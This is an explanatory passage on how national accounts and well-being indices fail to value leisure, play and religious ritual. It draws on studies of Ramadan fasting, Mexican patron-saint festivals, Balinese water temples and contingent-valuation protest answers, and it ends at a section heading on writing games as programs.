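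Scitovsky was critical of the work ethic. Di Giovinazzo (2022), in *The Cultural and Aesthetic Roots of The Joyless Economy*, reports that he blamed Americans' lack of taste partly on Puritan values and partly on schools that taught people to produce things but not to enjoy them. His model was the old leisured class, to which his own family belonged. He remembered summers on their Hungarian estate when the adults were too bored to enjoy being idle, but were too lazy to do anything about it. He spent those summers running wild in the same countryside as a boy, and for him they were a paradise. The value of free time evidently depends on more than how little people do with it.

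Passive leisure may also be a sensible response to a long working day. In a passage quoted in First Things' *In Defense of Leisure* (2012), the philosopher Bertrand Russell blames work for using up people's energy and predicts that with more leisure they would take up active pleasures again. If Russell is right, an evening of television can be the best choice for a tired person, and an adviser who replaced it with a drumming class would make the evening worse. A researcher could test the prediction by following people whose working hours fall while their pay stays the same, to see whether they watch less television after a few months of rest.

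## What national accounts and welfare indices count

When working hours fall, gross domestic product (GDP) tends to fall with them, whatever people do with the time they gain. GDP is the value of what an economy produces in a year, minus the goods and services used up in production. A village festival adds to GDP through spending on rice, cloth and a drummer, and a football match does so through spending on tickets, boots and pitch hire. The hours people spend walking or playing add nothing, and neither does any enjoyment beyond what they pay for.

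Suppose the village's drummers used to play for free and now charge 500. GDP rises by 500, although the festival sounds the same. It falls back by the same amount if the villagers return to doing their own drumming, even though some of them may prefer the festival that way.

### The third-person test

Most countries' statisticians follow an international manual, the System of National Accounts, which defines what counts as production. CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA* reproduces part of the 2008 edition's list, which includes goods and services that people supply to others, goods that households make for their own use, the housing that owner-occupiers provide for themselves, and the work of paid domestic staff. The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* keeps the same basic framework. Most unpaid services that households provide for themselves, such as cooking and cleaning,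 don't count as production.

The economist Margaret Reid proposed a wider definition of production in 1934, now known as the third-person test. As Gershuny (2025) roughly restates it in *Time-use and economic activity*, an activity is work if you could pay someone else to do it and still get what you wanted from it. Cooking is work by this test, because a dinner feeds you whoever made it, but eating is not, because you stay hungry if someone else eats the dinner. The table applies both boundaries to a festival.

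| Part of the festival | Counts towards GDP | Could someone else do it for you? |
|---|---|---|
| A hired drummer's playing | Yes | Yes |
| A costume that a family sews for itself | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| Cooking the family's own feast | Only with a paid cook | Yes |
| Walking with the lamp | No | No |
| Praying at the temple | No | No |

Play and prayer therefore fall outside production by definition, as do eating and sleeping, but this doesn't mean they are worthless. Gershuny classes leisure, exercise and religious practice as consumption, which he sees as the purpose of all work.

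The test also comes close to identifying process value. Nobody else can do the crossword for the woman who likes solving clues, so for her it is not work. But people don't always enjoy the activities that fail the test. Nobody can exercise on your behalf, even if you hate running and do it only for your health.

Statisticians have to apply the test of whether someone else could do the activity for you to types of activity, though the answer can depend on the person. A crossword, for example, is work for someone who wants the completed grid for a prize draw, but leisure for someone who enjoys solving it. Prayer can also count as work, since some families pay a priest to recite for them, and the priest's fee counts towards GDP. Some activities are work and leisure at once. A family that sings at its own feast provides music, which a band could have done, but also enjoys the singing, which a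 band could not have done for them.

Gershuny's classification shows how much a rule of thumb can miss. He counts shopping as unpaid work, though he acknowledges that some people enjoy wandering round a mall. He treats most travel as a means to something else, but he counts a trip as leisure if it lasts at least 20 minutes and begins and ends at home, as a stroll round the neighbourhood might. If a family carried the lamp to the temple and wrote only "walking" in their diary, that part of the evening would count as travel.

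### Why housework gets an account of its own

The current system includes the third-person test, although GDP still leaves out most of the unpaid work that passes it. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) describe guidance for the new edition that applies the test to unpaid household services. According to Gershuny, the 2025 edition recommends that countries value such services in "extended accounts" published alongside GDP.

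A draft chapter of the manual, the United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, explains why statisticians are interested in housework. The same work can fall inside or outside the production boundary, so moving it across can look like a change in the economy. Gershuny reports that domestic servants may have made up 20 per cent of paid work in Britain in the 1920s. Household machines and unpaid work later replaced most of them, so much of the cleaning continued but stopped counting towards GDP. Prayer rarely moves across the boundary, so statisticians have less reason to track it.

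Extended accounts need a price for each unpaid hour. One option is to use what the person could have earned in that time, as economists often do for leisure. Gershuny objects that a dentist's home-made cake could then be worth twelve times as much as a pastry chef's, even though most people would rather eat the chef's. He prefers to price what people consume by finding something similar on sale, such as a restaurant meal for dinner at home or a hotel room for a night's sleep. This could work for an evening of cards if a club nearby charges for a table, but a ritual fast has no obvious equivalent on sale.

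Extended accounts would include the cooking but not any pleasure in it, so a cook who loves preparing the feast and one who dreads it would contribute the same amount. Gershuny accepts this as a consequence of the test, which treats work purely as a means to consumption.

### From Kuznets's warning to a price for leisure

The production boundary used to be narrower. Adam Smith left services out of his account of the economy, so he would not have counted the drummer's fee. According to Gershuny, services seem to have entered British economic statistics only in the late nineteenth century.

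The economist Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official American national accounts, warned the Senate in 1934 that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in the United Nations' *Counting What Counts*, 2026). IPSP (2026), a paper from the International Panel on Social Progress, notes that this warning came in his letter introducing the accounts. It adds that Britain and the United States then relied on measures of industrial production to organise their economies for the Second World War, and that the rebuilding of Europe entrenched this approach. Governments that needed to know what their factories could produce had good reason to leave out activities such as card games.

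The present manual takes a similar position to Kuznets's. Another draft chapter, the United Nations' *Measuring well-being*, does not claim that GDP growth is a suitable measure of welfare. It explains that the accounts cover the outputs of economic activity, not outcomes such as people's quality of life. Anyone who uses GDP to decide whether a festival is worth holding is therefore using it for a purpose its compilers do not claim it serves.

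In 1972, William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to build a better measure for the United States, the Measure of Economic Welfare. According to Jones and Klenow's *Beyond GDP?* (2010), it combined consumption with leisure, added a value for household work and deducted the disadvantages of city life.

Adding leisure can change the total enormously, and the result depends on an assumption that is hard to test. Suppose a woman is awake for 5,840 hours a year, works 2,500 of them at 10 dollars an hour, and spends everything she earns. A generation later, her daughter works 2,000 hours at an inflation-adjusted 20 dollars an hour and also spends everything. The table compares them.

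| Measure | Mother | Daughter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption alone | 25,000 | 40,000 | 60% |
| Consumption plus leisure at 10 dollars an hour for both | 58,400 | 78,400 | 34% |
| Consumption plus leisure at each woman's own wage | 58,400 | 116,800 | 100% |

Leisure makes up more than half of the mother's total. Counting it can make progress look much slower or much faster than consumption alone suggests, depending on whether an hour of leisure becomes more valuable when wages rise. A higher wage doesn't by itself make an evening of cards more enjoyable. But if better music, lighting or sports equipment has improved the daughter's free time, true growth may lie between the two figures.

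### Living a random life in France or America

Jones and Klenow account for leisure without adding its dollar value to consumption. They imagine a person who will live an entire life in some country without knowing in advance whether they will be rich or poor, work long or short hours, or die young. They calculate what share of American consumption would make this person indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in the other country. This share, λ, is the country's consumption-equivalent welfare. If λ is 0.5, living in that country is as good as living in the United States with everyone's consumption cut by half.

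In a simplified version of their model, the value of a year of life is

u = ū + log c + v − σ²/2

Here c is average consumption, σ² measures how unequal consumption is, and v is the effect of working hours. The constant ū stands for whatever else makes a year worth living. Writing e for life expectancy and comparing France (F) with the United States (US) gives

log λ = (e_F − e_US)/e_US × u_F (longevity)

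  + log c_F − log c_US (consumption)

  + v_F − v_US (leisure)

  − (σ²_F − σ²_US)/2 (inequality)

The logarithms mean that the same percentage increase in consumption is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one. With Jones and Klenow's main assumptions, the effect of working hours is

v = −7.1 × (hours worked in the year ÷ 5,840)²

Counting children and retired people, the average American worked 877 hours a year in the mid-2000s and the average French person worked 535. This makes v about −0.16 for the United States and −0.06 for France, so the French advantage in leisure is about 0.10. The full calculation uses household surveys and gives less weight to later years of life, which reduces the advantage to 0.083, equivalent to about 9 per cent more consumption.

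France's income per person was 67 per cent of the American level, but its welfare was 92 per cent. The table expresses each part of the difference as a percentage, and the effects multiply rather than add.

| Difference from the United States | Effect on French welfare relative to income |
|---|---|
| Longer lives | +17% |
| A smaller share of income goes to consumption | −14% |
| More leisure on average | +9% |
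| More equal consumption | +11% |
| More equal working hours | +13% |

Without the gain from average leisure, French welfare would be about 84 per cent of the American level instead of 92. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*, a summary by Jones and Klenow, says that longer lives, lower inequality and more leisure each add roughly 10 percentage points, though leisure is the smallest of the gains in the detailed figures.

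The largest gain from inequality comes from how working hours are distributed among the French. The loss from working, v, depends on the square of hours worked, so long hours do disproportionate harm. If one person works 1,754 hours and another doesn't work at all, their average loss is twice what it would be if each worked 877. v is zero for anyone who doesn't work, whether that person is a child, a retiree or someone who has looked for a job for months.

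### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

Jones and Klenow also found a correlation of 0.98 between the logarithms of welfare and GDP per person across the 13 countries with detailed survey data. Critics of GDP have to account for this result, because it suggests that counting leisure doesn't change which countries are rich and which are poor. Both measures give the same answer about whether people are better off in Italy or India.

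The correlation is so high partly because incomes differ so much, with the richest country's more than 64 times the poorest's. The median gap between a country's welfare and its income was still about 35 per cent. That gap hardly affects a comparison between Malawi and Spain, but it can mislead someone choosing between two policies for Spain. Singapore is an extreme case from the wider set of countries, with income at 117 per cent of the American level and welfare at 57 per cent, mostly because Singaporeans consume less than half of what they produce, but also because they work long hours.

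Average leisure had little effect on nearly every comparison. The effect ranged from a loss of about 2 per cent of consumption in Malawi to a gain of about 9 per cent in France. For South Africa in 1993 the gain was nearly 6 per cent, because people there worked an average of 650 hours a year. Some of them would presumably have preferred a job, but the formula counts unwanted free time the same as wanted free time.

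The correlation can't show whether GDP undervalues play, because Jones and Klenow don't measure play either. They derive the value of leisure from the after-tax wages of American workers aged 25 to 55 and apply it everywhere. Leisure in their data means every waking hour outside paid work, self-employment and subsistence farming, so it includes scrubbing floors as well as dancing. For a retired man, the leisure term, v, is zero whether he spends the day at a festival or alone in his kitchen.

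Some of the value of his festival does enter the calculation through ū. Jones and Klenow set ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, a figure based on research into the value of a life. If people want to stay alive partly because they enjoy festivals, that figure should reflect it. But ū is the same for every country, so a country that abolished its festivals would keep the same ū. And when a country's life expectancy rises, the formula credits longevity with the value of the extra festivals people live to enjoy. This misattribution is harmless when the aim is to value longer lives, but not when it is to decide whether to keep the festivals.

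### The United Nations' 31 indicators

The other approach is to use several indicators instead of a single number. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend indicators that would complement GDP. *Counting What Counts*, the group's report, proposes 31. Five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 current well-being, six equity and inclusion, and six the resources that will support future well-being.

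None of the 31 indicators covers leisure, cultural activity or religious activity, although the report mentions cultural rights among human rights, and religion among the group identities that can leave people at a disadvantage.

One indicator measures time use, as the proportion of time people spend on unpaid domestic and care work. Only 46 per cent of countries produce this figure, on average once every five years. It includes the three days a woman spends cooking for the festival, but none of the indicators include the time people spend dancing there.

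Two other indicators can count free time as a problem. One is labour underutilisation, which rises when people want more work than they can get, while no indicator rises when they want more free time than they can get. The other is the share of young people who are not in education, employment or training, which the experts use as a measure of human capital. It makes sense as a warning about wasted talent, but it would also include a 19-year-old who spends a year on pilgrimage. The experts also write that work provides dignity and self-realisation beyond its pay, a kind of process value, but they don't discuss the same benefits in play.

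A festival could still affect the indicators for life satisfaction, loneliness and trust. The loneliness indicator is the proportion of people who say they felt lonely for much of the previous day. If a town's festivals bring people together, fewer of them may say so, but an official could not tell from the indicators that the festivals were responsible. The official could cut the festival budget to pay for something that has its own indicator, and would learn what the town had lost only if loneliness later rose and somebody worked out why.

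The experts looked for indicators with wide coverage and agreed methods, and took close to half of them from the UN's existing development goals. They don't argue that leisure is unimportant, but leaving it out was a choice. IISD's *UNECE Issues Guidelines to Measure Well-being Beyond GDP* reports that the UN's own Economic Commission for Europe published guidelines in September 2025 that make "work and leisure" one of ten dimensions of well-being. The expert group wants each country to adapt the indicators to its own priorities, so a government could add one for time with friends or attendance at festivals.

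The group could not agree on a headline number to publish alongside GDP. One option would start with household income per person, adjust it for inequality and reduce it for shortfalls in health, environmental quality and possibly other areas. The weights would come from people's preferences, which researchers might infer from choices, surveys or the relationship between each area and life satisfaction. The index could later include more areas. If leisure were one of them, any error in valuing free time by those methods would carry over into the index.

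Governments are still negotiating, and resumed talks on 10 November 2026 with the aim of a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2026). Submissions to the talks were divided over whether to have a headline number. Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics.

### What a total of leisure hours misses

If a government added an indicator for hours of leisure, it would correct an omission. But even if the indicator excluded housework, it would give equal weight to an evening in the choir and an evening of scrolling that someone regrets. Valuing both at the average undervalues the choir and overvalues the scrolling. The indicator would therefore undervalue whichever activities people value more than the average hour, probably including many festivals, but not leisure as a whole.

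The total also does not reflect whether people are free at the same time. Suppose the five friends with a shared Sunday each move their day off to a different weekday instead of working more. Their pay and hours of leisure stay the same, so GDP, Jones and Klenow's measure and an indicator for leisure hours would not change. But together the friends lose the whole 200 a week that their shared Sunday was worth to them.

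Households can also spend less time together as they buy more. Gershuny recalls *Middletown*, a study of an American city in the 1920s, which described whole households gathering round their only radio. As electronics became cheaper, families bought several televisions and computers, and they stopped listening or watching together. GDP included the new purchases. A record of leisure hours might show no change, since four people can have the same amount of free time whether they spend it in one room or in separate rooms. Some family members were no doubt glad to choose their own programmes, so it isn't obvious that the household lost overall, and neither measure would show whether it did.

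The draft chapter on well-being and sustainability lists people's connections with each other among the things they consume outside the production boundary, but concludes that statisticians can't yet measure social capital, the networks and institutions that help a society function, well enough to include it in the accounts. The accounts would therefore record a procession of forty families, at best, as forty separate entries for leisure.

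## Rituals that lower output, and how to judge their worth

If a village spends planting week in a procession and harvests less maize as a result, GDP falls, and the national accounts don't record what the procession was worth. Any ritual that lowers output therefore looks like a loss. To judge whether it is, a researcher has to measure how much the ritual reduces output and then look elsewhere for what people gain from it. Even the lost output is hard to measure, because religious practice may make people poorer, but poverty may also make them more religious. Economists have addressed this problem by using quirks of the calendar that nobody chose for economic reasons.

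### A fast that changes length

During the month of Ramadan, Muslims do not eat or drink between dawn and sunset. The Islamic calendar is lunar and its year is 10 or 11 days shorter than the solar year, so Ramadan moves through all the seasons about every 33 years. The daily fast is longer in Turkey than in Bangladesh, which is closer to the equator, when Ramadan falls in the northern summer, and shorter when it falls in winter.

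The economists Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, used this pattern to estimate how the length of the fast affects growth in output per worker. For 29 countries where at least three-quarters of the people are Muslim, they found that between 1950 and 2011

growth = −0.127 × log(daily fasting hours) + country effect + year effect

The country effect covers everything about a country that stays the same, and the year effect covers whatever happens to all the countries at once, including the season in which Ramadan falls. The estimate therefore depends on whether a country grows more slowly than usual when its fast is unusually long compared with fasts elsewhere. If one country fasts for 15 hours a day and another for 13.6, the formula predicts about 1.2 percentage points less growth in the first country that year. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott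 report a gap of just over 1 point between Turkey and Bangladesh when their fasts differ most, by 1.4 hours. The length of the fast made no difference in countries with few Muslims, so the season is an unlikely explanation.

The result measures the effect of longer fasts, not of Ramadan itself. Every Muslim country observes Ramadan every year, so there is no year without it for comparison, and Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott call extending their formula to a fast of zero hours "patently absurd". Turkey also regains in years when Ramadan comes in winter what it loses when Ramadan comes in summer, so neither country falls steadily behind.

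People who fast might produce less because they are tired or because they choose to work less. Only the choice to work less is evidence that something else was worth more to them than the lost output. Manufacturing wages grew faster in years with longer fasts, which suggests that people were offering less work. If fasting had only made workers less productive, employers would have wanted fewer of them and wages would hardly have grown faster. After a long fast, Muslims were also less likely to call work more important than religion or leisure. But manufacturing is a small part of many of these economies, and the evidence that employment grew more slowly is weak, so exhaustion probably explains some of the loss.

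### Poorer and happier

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott then used World Values Survey interviews with about 72,000 Muslims in 83 countries, conducted between 1981 and 2014. Muslims reported being happier and more satisfied with their lives after longer fasts. The largest gap in fasting length between Turkey and Bangladesh corresponds to a difference of about 5 percentage points in the share who say they are quite or very happy. The length of the fast had no effect on the answers of non-Muslims in non-Muslim countries.

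The same extra 1.4 hours therefore counts as a loss in GDP and a gain in subjective well-being. The respondents had also lived through the slower growth, so their answers already reflect any harm it did them.

Hardly any of the interviews took place during Ramadan, so the results can't owe much to a passing mood during the fast, or to people saying what they think a devout person should say while fasting. In the last of the six waves the researchers used, the only one with interview dates, under 1 per cent of interviews fell in Ramadan. But people may still misjudge their lives, or describe them too favourably, months later. Ordinary meals might seem better after a hard fast, or people might feel that it would be ungrateful to complain. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledge that they assume reported well-being is at least a rough guide to welfare.

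The size of the effect is another reason for caution, though its direction is easier to believe. The estimate implies that fasting 1.4 hours longer each day for a month raises average life satisfaction by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, which is a lot for one month's change in mealtimes. The data cover only six waves of the survey, so each country provides few comparisons, however many people answered.

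### Why a harder rule might help

Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott use the economist Laurence Iannaccone's 1992 theory to explain why people would be happier with a stricter rule. The theory treats a religious group as a club whose members get more out of its activities when the others take part wholeheartedly, but each member is tempted to leave the effort to someone else. A demanding rule can reduce this problem by putting off people who would contribute little. It can also make it harder for the rest to spend their time elsewhere, as fasting makes it harder to join friends for lunch.

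Suppose ten people meet for evening meals and prayers. Six of them cook, sing and stay to the end, while the other four eat and leave. The evening's value to each person is 10 times the share of those present who take a full part, so it is worth 6 to each of them. The group then requires its members to fast during the day, a hardship of 3 for each of the six and 12 for each of the four. The four leave the group, because the evening can never be worth more than 10 to them. Everyone who remains takes a full part, so the evening is now worth 10 to each of them, or 7 after subtracting the hardship. Each is better off by 1 than before the fast was required, even though none of them likes being hungry.

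An analyst who valued the two parts separately would put the fast at −3 and the meal at 10, and recommend keeping only the meal. The other four would come back, and the evening would again be worth 6. The analyst would have credited the meal with value that depended on the fast.

The rule may still be bad for the ten as a whole. Their total falls from 60 to 42, so the four who left would each need to find something worth 4.5 to make up the difference. A survey of only the people still at the table would not show this.

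Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott found much of what the theory predicts. After longer fasts, Muslims were less likely to be active members of a religious organisation and more likely, by about the same amount, to be active in another kind of organisation, such as a sports club or a trade union. People whose age, education and other characteristics predicted weak commitment went to services less often, while attendance among the more committed rose relative to theirs. Happiness rose in every group, including the least committed. The survey covered anyone who still identified as Muslim, so the gain doesn't come from counting only those who kept attending services.

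The club example also leaves out a drop in trust after longer fasts. The share of Muslims who agreed that most people can be trusted fell by about 4 percentage points for the extra 1.4 hours. Religious groups may build trust better than the groups people joined instead. Slower growth could also have made people less trusting, and Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott can't rule this out.

Many people who fast would say, more simply, that they do it because God commands it. A longer fast could then be worth more to them as a greater act of devotion, regardless of who joins them in the evening. The data don't show how much of the happiness comes from devotion and how much from better company. Another demanding rule might work just as well if the happiness all came from company, but not if it came from keeping this particular fast.

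### Saints' days and the maize harvest

A ritual that interferes with work in the same way every year could do more lasting harm than a fast whose length varies. Montero and Yang (2022), in *Religious Festivals and Economic Development*, looked for such harm in Mexico, where towns celebrate their patron saint's day with masses, processions, fireworks and feasting. The Vatican sets the date of each saint's day. Spanish colonisers usually assigned a town its saint when they founded or conquered it, often choosing one who resembled a local god or on whose day they had arrived. According to some oral histories, people drew the saint's name from a bowl.

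The best time to plant maize also varies from place to place, so some towns hold their festival when people are needed in the fields and others don't. Montero and Yang counted a festival as clashing with farming if it fell in the 30 days before the best planting date or the 30 days after the best harvest date. They used the Vatican's festival dates and planting dates estimated from climate data, because a town might have moved its actual festival or planting to avoid a clash. Festivals were no rarer in these periods than at other times, which suggests that nobody picked saints with farming in mind.

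Montero and Yang compared 1,593 municipalities in central and southern Mexico, about 12 per cent of which had a clash. In 2010, household income was roughly 20 per cent lower in those municipalities than in similar ones without a clash, though the plausible range is about 5 to 30 per cent. They estimate that the region's GDP is 4.2 per cent lower as a result. This assumes that the affected places would also have had about a fifth more inhabitants without the clashes, so part of the estimated loss reflects a smaller population rather than lower income per person.

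They argue that a festival before planting takes time and money that farmers would otherwise spend on preparing the land and buying seed and fertiliser. After the harvest, people have cash and may spend on a festival what they would otherwise have saved for the next planting. Where festivals clashed with farming, the value of maize grown per hectare was about 7 per cent lower, and more people still worked in agriculture.

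This doesn't show that festivals make people poor. Nearly all the municipalities hold one, so Montero and Yang can't say how any of them would have fared without it. Festivals a month or two away from planting and harvest had no clear effect on income. The loss comes from the date, so a town might recover the income by moving its procession to a quieter month. Montero and Yang call this "a bit inconceivable in practice", since the saint's day is the reason for the festival. A devout villager might not consider a procession on another day the same rite.

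### Why a costly date can last

Towns have kept these dates for centuries, and 84 per cent of municipalities celebrate on the official day. An economist who relied on revealed preference might conclude that the date is worth more to the towns than a fifth of their income.

That would follow only if they knew how much income they were giving up. Montero and Yang point out that if a clash slows a town's growth by 0.1 per cent a year, its income falls about 20 per cent behind over 200 years. After one year, a household that could have earned 10,000 pesos earns 9,990. A late frost or a bad week at the market would hide the difference, and nobody can see the harvest they would have had if their town celebrated a different saint. Historical figures fit such a slow effect. Population density, a common stand-in for prosperity where income records don't exist, was no lower in the affected places in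 1570 or 1650, but it was lower by 1900.

So the survival of the date doesn't prove that people prefer the trade or that they would reject it. Montero and Yang also found signs of a benefit. In surveys between 2008 and 2018, people in municipalities with a clash were more religious and took part more in community groups, such as parents' associations. These estimates are imprecise because the surveys covered only 131 municipalities. Income inequality was lower too, but Montero and Yang measured it as the gap between higher and lower earnings, which would also narrow if everyone's earnings fell by the same percentage.

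The higher religiosity is hard to interpret. A festival that costs more may be a stronger sign of devotion, as in the club theory, and may draw people further into religious life. But lower incomes and less schooling could also keep people religious. Someone may value the saint's day highly partly because it has kept the town poor. If asked whether the festival is worth its cost, that person would answer sincerely, but might have answered differently if the town's history had been different. Montero and Yang conclude that the overall effect on people's well-being is "ambiguous".

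Spending on the festivals is no clearer as evidence. In many towns, households take turns as sponsors, paying for much of the food, drink and fireworks and giving up a good deal of time. In one village in Oaxaca in 1973, each sponsor spent the equivalent of about $2,200 in 2020 money. Some households sought the role for the prestige, while others took it under pressure. One anthropologist reported that people typically said they hadn't wanted the job because "it robs me of time and money". An analyst who treated the $2,200 as the festival's value to the sponsor would also be counting money spent to avoid offending the neighbours.

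### The water temples of Bali

In Mexico the ritual calendar interferes with farming. According to the anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing, Bali's ritual calendar made farming more productive, and planners who didn't know this replaced it.

Balinese rice farmers belong to associations called subaks, whose members share a source of water. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017) describes the problem they face in deciding when to plant. If everyone plants at once, farmers downstream may run short of water. If they plant at different times, insects, rats and plant diseases always have a wet field to live in. Leaving a large area fallow at the same time starves the pests, but this works only if the farmers upstream share their water.

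Suppose a full harvest is worth 10 to each of two farmers. If they plant at different times, pests cost each of them 4, leaving each with 6. If they plant together, the upstream farmer gets 10, but the downstream farmer loses 5 for lack of water, gets only 5, and would rather plant separately. If the upstream farmer gives up water worth 2, and this cuts the downstream farmer's loss to 3, they end up with 8 and 7. Both then do better than they would by planting separately, as long as the upstream farmer keeps the bargain.

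With thousands of farmers, somebody has to set planting dates and get people to respect them. Subak leaders agree when to plant at meetings in water temples, each of which may serve a dozen or more subaks. Once a year, subak members also bring offerings to a temple beside the crater lake that feeds much of the island's irrigation, and receive guidance about when to start. The rites are expensive. Lansing, quoted by Brooks and colleagues, describes the offerings as "a relentless series of obligations on households".

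In the early 1970s the Indonesian government introduced faster-ripening varieties of rice, along with fertilisers and pesticides. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* explains that farmers then had to replant as soon as they had harvested, instead of following the temple schedule. By 1977 the new rice covered 70 per cent of southern Bali's main rice-growing area, according to an account by the business school INSEAD that draws on Lansing's later work. Harvests improved at first, but a year or two later local officials reported "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", which planners dismissed as coincidence. *SBE Nuggets*, a US National Science Foundation page, quotes Lansing as saying that the powers of the temples were "entirely invisible to the planners".

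This would be a clear case of omission, because the planners counted rice and perhaps the cost of the offerings, but not the temples' contribution to the harvest. The Complexity Science Hub describes a computer model by Lansing, Stefan Thurner and colleagues in which adjustments by individual farmers can lead a whole watershed towards a good pattern of planting. The system could have arisen this way, without a central planner.

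Other specialists on Bali dispute parts of Lansing's account. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, objects that Lansing leaves out the lords and rulers who helped to manage irrigation, and accuses him of reading historical sources to fit his theory. Who ran the system matters less for the value of the calendar than for the history of Balinese politics, since a schedule that a lord helped to impose could still control pests.

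The objection about pests matters more here. Hauser-Schäublin cites another critic, Andrew Vayda, who argues that Lansing ruled out other explanations for the outbreaks from the beginning, and that the two main insect pests had been much less of a threat before the new rice arrived. Because the government changed the seeds, the chemicals and the timetable at about the same time, the outbreaks that followed don't show how much each change contributed, and the temple schedule may have done less to keep pests down in earlier centuries than Lansing thinks. Brooks and colleagues accept that synchronised planting controls pests, but they rely on hypothetical scenarios to explain how the system arose because the written and archaeological records have gaps.

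### If an app could set the planting dates

Even if Lansing is right about everything, he has shown that the rites were useful, not that they were valuable in themselves. This distinction affects whether we should advise people to keep the rites once something else can do the same job.

Suppose the temple rites add 6 units to a household's harvest and use 4 units' worth of offerings and time. A planner who looks only at what the rites use abolishes them, while one who has read Lansing keeps them for the net gain of 2. If someone then invents an app that sets the planting dates just as well and uses 1 unit, the net gain from the app is 5, so the second planner also abolishes the rites.

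If taking part in the rites is worth another 5 to the household for its own sake, the temple's total is 6 + 5 − 4 = 7, and both planners have made a mistake. The second planner counts the harvest but still leaves out this process value. Defending a ritual only by its hidden usefulness fails once something else provides the same benefit more efficiently.

A substitute for the rites may be harder to find than it looks. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the rites matter for discipline, perhaps more than the fines that subaks impose for stealing water. The app wouldn't raise anyone's harvest by 6 if farmers upstream ignored it. If Brooks and colleagues are right, the rites would work partly because people see them as more than a scheduling device, so the useful part couldn't easily be separated from the rest.

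The Balinese case is also weak evidence of how often rituals are productive, because researchers have more reason to write about a ceremony that turns out to control pests than about one that doesn't. The Mexican saints' days are a useful contrast, since similar devotion there seems to have lowered the harvest.

### Refusing to name a price

Researchers could also ask people directly what a ritual is worth to them. A common method is contingent valuation, which the OECD describes as asking people what they would pay for a hypothetical change or accept as compensation. A survey might ask the villagers how much they would pay to save the lamp procession. Some would name a sum, and others would call the question insulting.

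The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term sacred values for things a community treats as beyond comparison with money. In one experiment, he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator choosing between paying to save a child and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of an administrator who spent a long time considering the trade, even if he finally chose to save the child.

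Offering people more money can make them more opposed to a deal. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, with colleagues, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that involved giving up something many of them held sacred. Among those people, adding money to a deal increased anger and opposition, while a symbolic concession from the other side reduced them. A method that assumes people always prefer more money to less would predict the opposite effect of adding money. It would predict that villagers who refuse to cancel a procession for 500 might agree for 5,000, when the larger offer might offend them more.

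Analysts call refusals of this kind protest answers, and often delete them. Suppose an analyst asks ten households the question about the lamp procession. Five would pay 10 each, two would pay 45 each, and three refuse to name a sum. The average is 20 if the analyst deletes the refusals and 14 if the analyst counts them as zero.

| Treatment of the three refusals | Average value per household |
|---|---|
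| Delete them | 20 |
| Count each as 0 | 14 |
| Count each as 100, because these households would give up that much in other ways | 44 |
| Count each as 10, because they mildly like the procession but think the temple should pay | 17 |

If the three households are the ones who carry the lamp every year, deleting them removes the most committed people from the data and cuts the average by more than half. Counting them as zero lowers it further. But if they merely object to the bill, deleting them raises the average slightly. For this reason, *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation* (Halstead, Luloff and Stevens) warns that deleting such households may bias the results in a direction that can't be known in advance.

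People protest for different reasons. *Fairness in the Contingent Valuation of Environmental Public Goods* (Jorgensen, Wilson and Heberlein, 2001) lists several that don't involve sacred values, for example that paying is someone else's responsibility, that people already pay enough or that the government wastes money. A refusal therefore shows that the survey failed to measure what the person thinks the thing is worth, not that the person thinks it is priceless.

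Moral refusals are common. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put the usual share of protesters at about 20 per cent of respondents. In their own survey, on farm animal welfare, it was 32 per cent, and many of these people had moral reasons. Only 8 per cent of participants both protested and offered nothing, so an analyst who looked for protests only among people offering nothing would have missed most of them and treated the sums they offered as ordinary prices. Rituals are a different subject, but a survey about a fast or a procession would probably meet at least as many moral objections.

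Other methods handle such people no better. Someone who turns down every offer up to 1,000 may value the rite at more than that or may refuse to sell it at any price, and the offers can't show which. Pooling ratings gives their view the same weight as that of a neighbour who hardly cares.

A refusal can also overstate how much a person values a rite. Someone who turns down an imaginary offer gives up no real money, and someone who expects the survey to influence the council may exaggerate. People who hold a rite sacred also make trade-offs around it. The rules of Ramadan exempt the ill, the elderly, travellers and breastfeeding women, so Muslims weigh the fast against health and hardship even though they don't put a price on it. Refusing money for a rite therefore doesn't mean that a person puts it above everything else.

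In the survey that Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott used, Muslims reported how happy and satisfied they were and did not have to put a price on the fast, so the most devout could answer without taking offence. But some of them might object that they fast because God requires it, and that they would be right to do so even if it made them miserable.

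## Ways to record value that lies in the doing

Prices, ratings and happiness scores can record only an amount, so they can't show that someone fasts because God requires it. Some researchers have proposed ways to record more, such as what a person is trying to do and why. Others would change how AI assistants behave when they don't know this. A planner can also leave an activity unmeasured and protect the time it needs.

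| Proposal | What it takes in | What it produces | Error it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write goals as programs | People's descriptions of their games | A program that scores a player's actions | Omission, misattribution | Translating each description |
| Ask for reasons | Interviews about choices | A map of values and where each applies | Omission, misattribution | Interview time, and reliance on the interviewer |
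| Give assistants a role | Agreed standards for good help | Rules for when to help, ask or hold back | None directly, but it limits harm from misattribution | Reaching agreement |
| Protect time | What the activity needs, such as a free evening | A limit that planners must respect | None directly, but it limits harm from all three | Whatever else the time could have produced |

None of these puts a price on an activity, so none directly corrects underpricing.

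### Writing a game as a program

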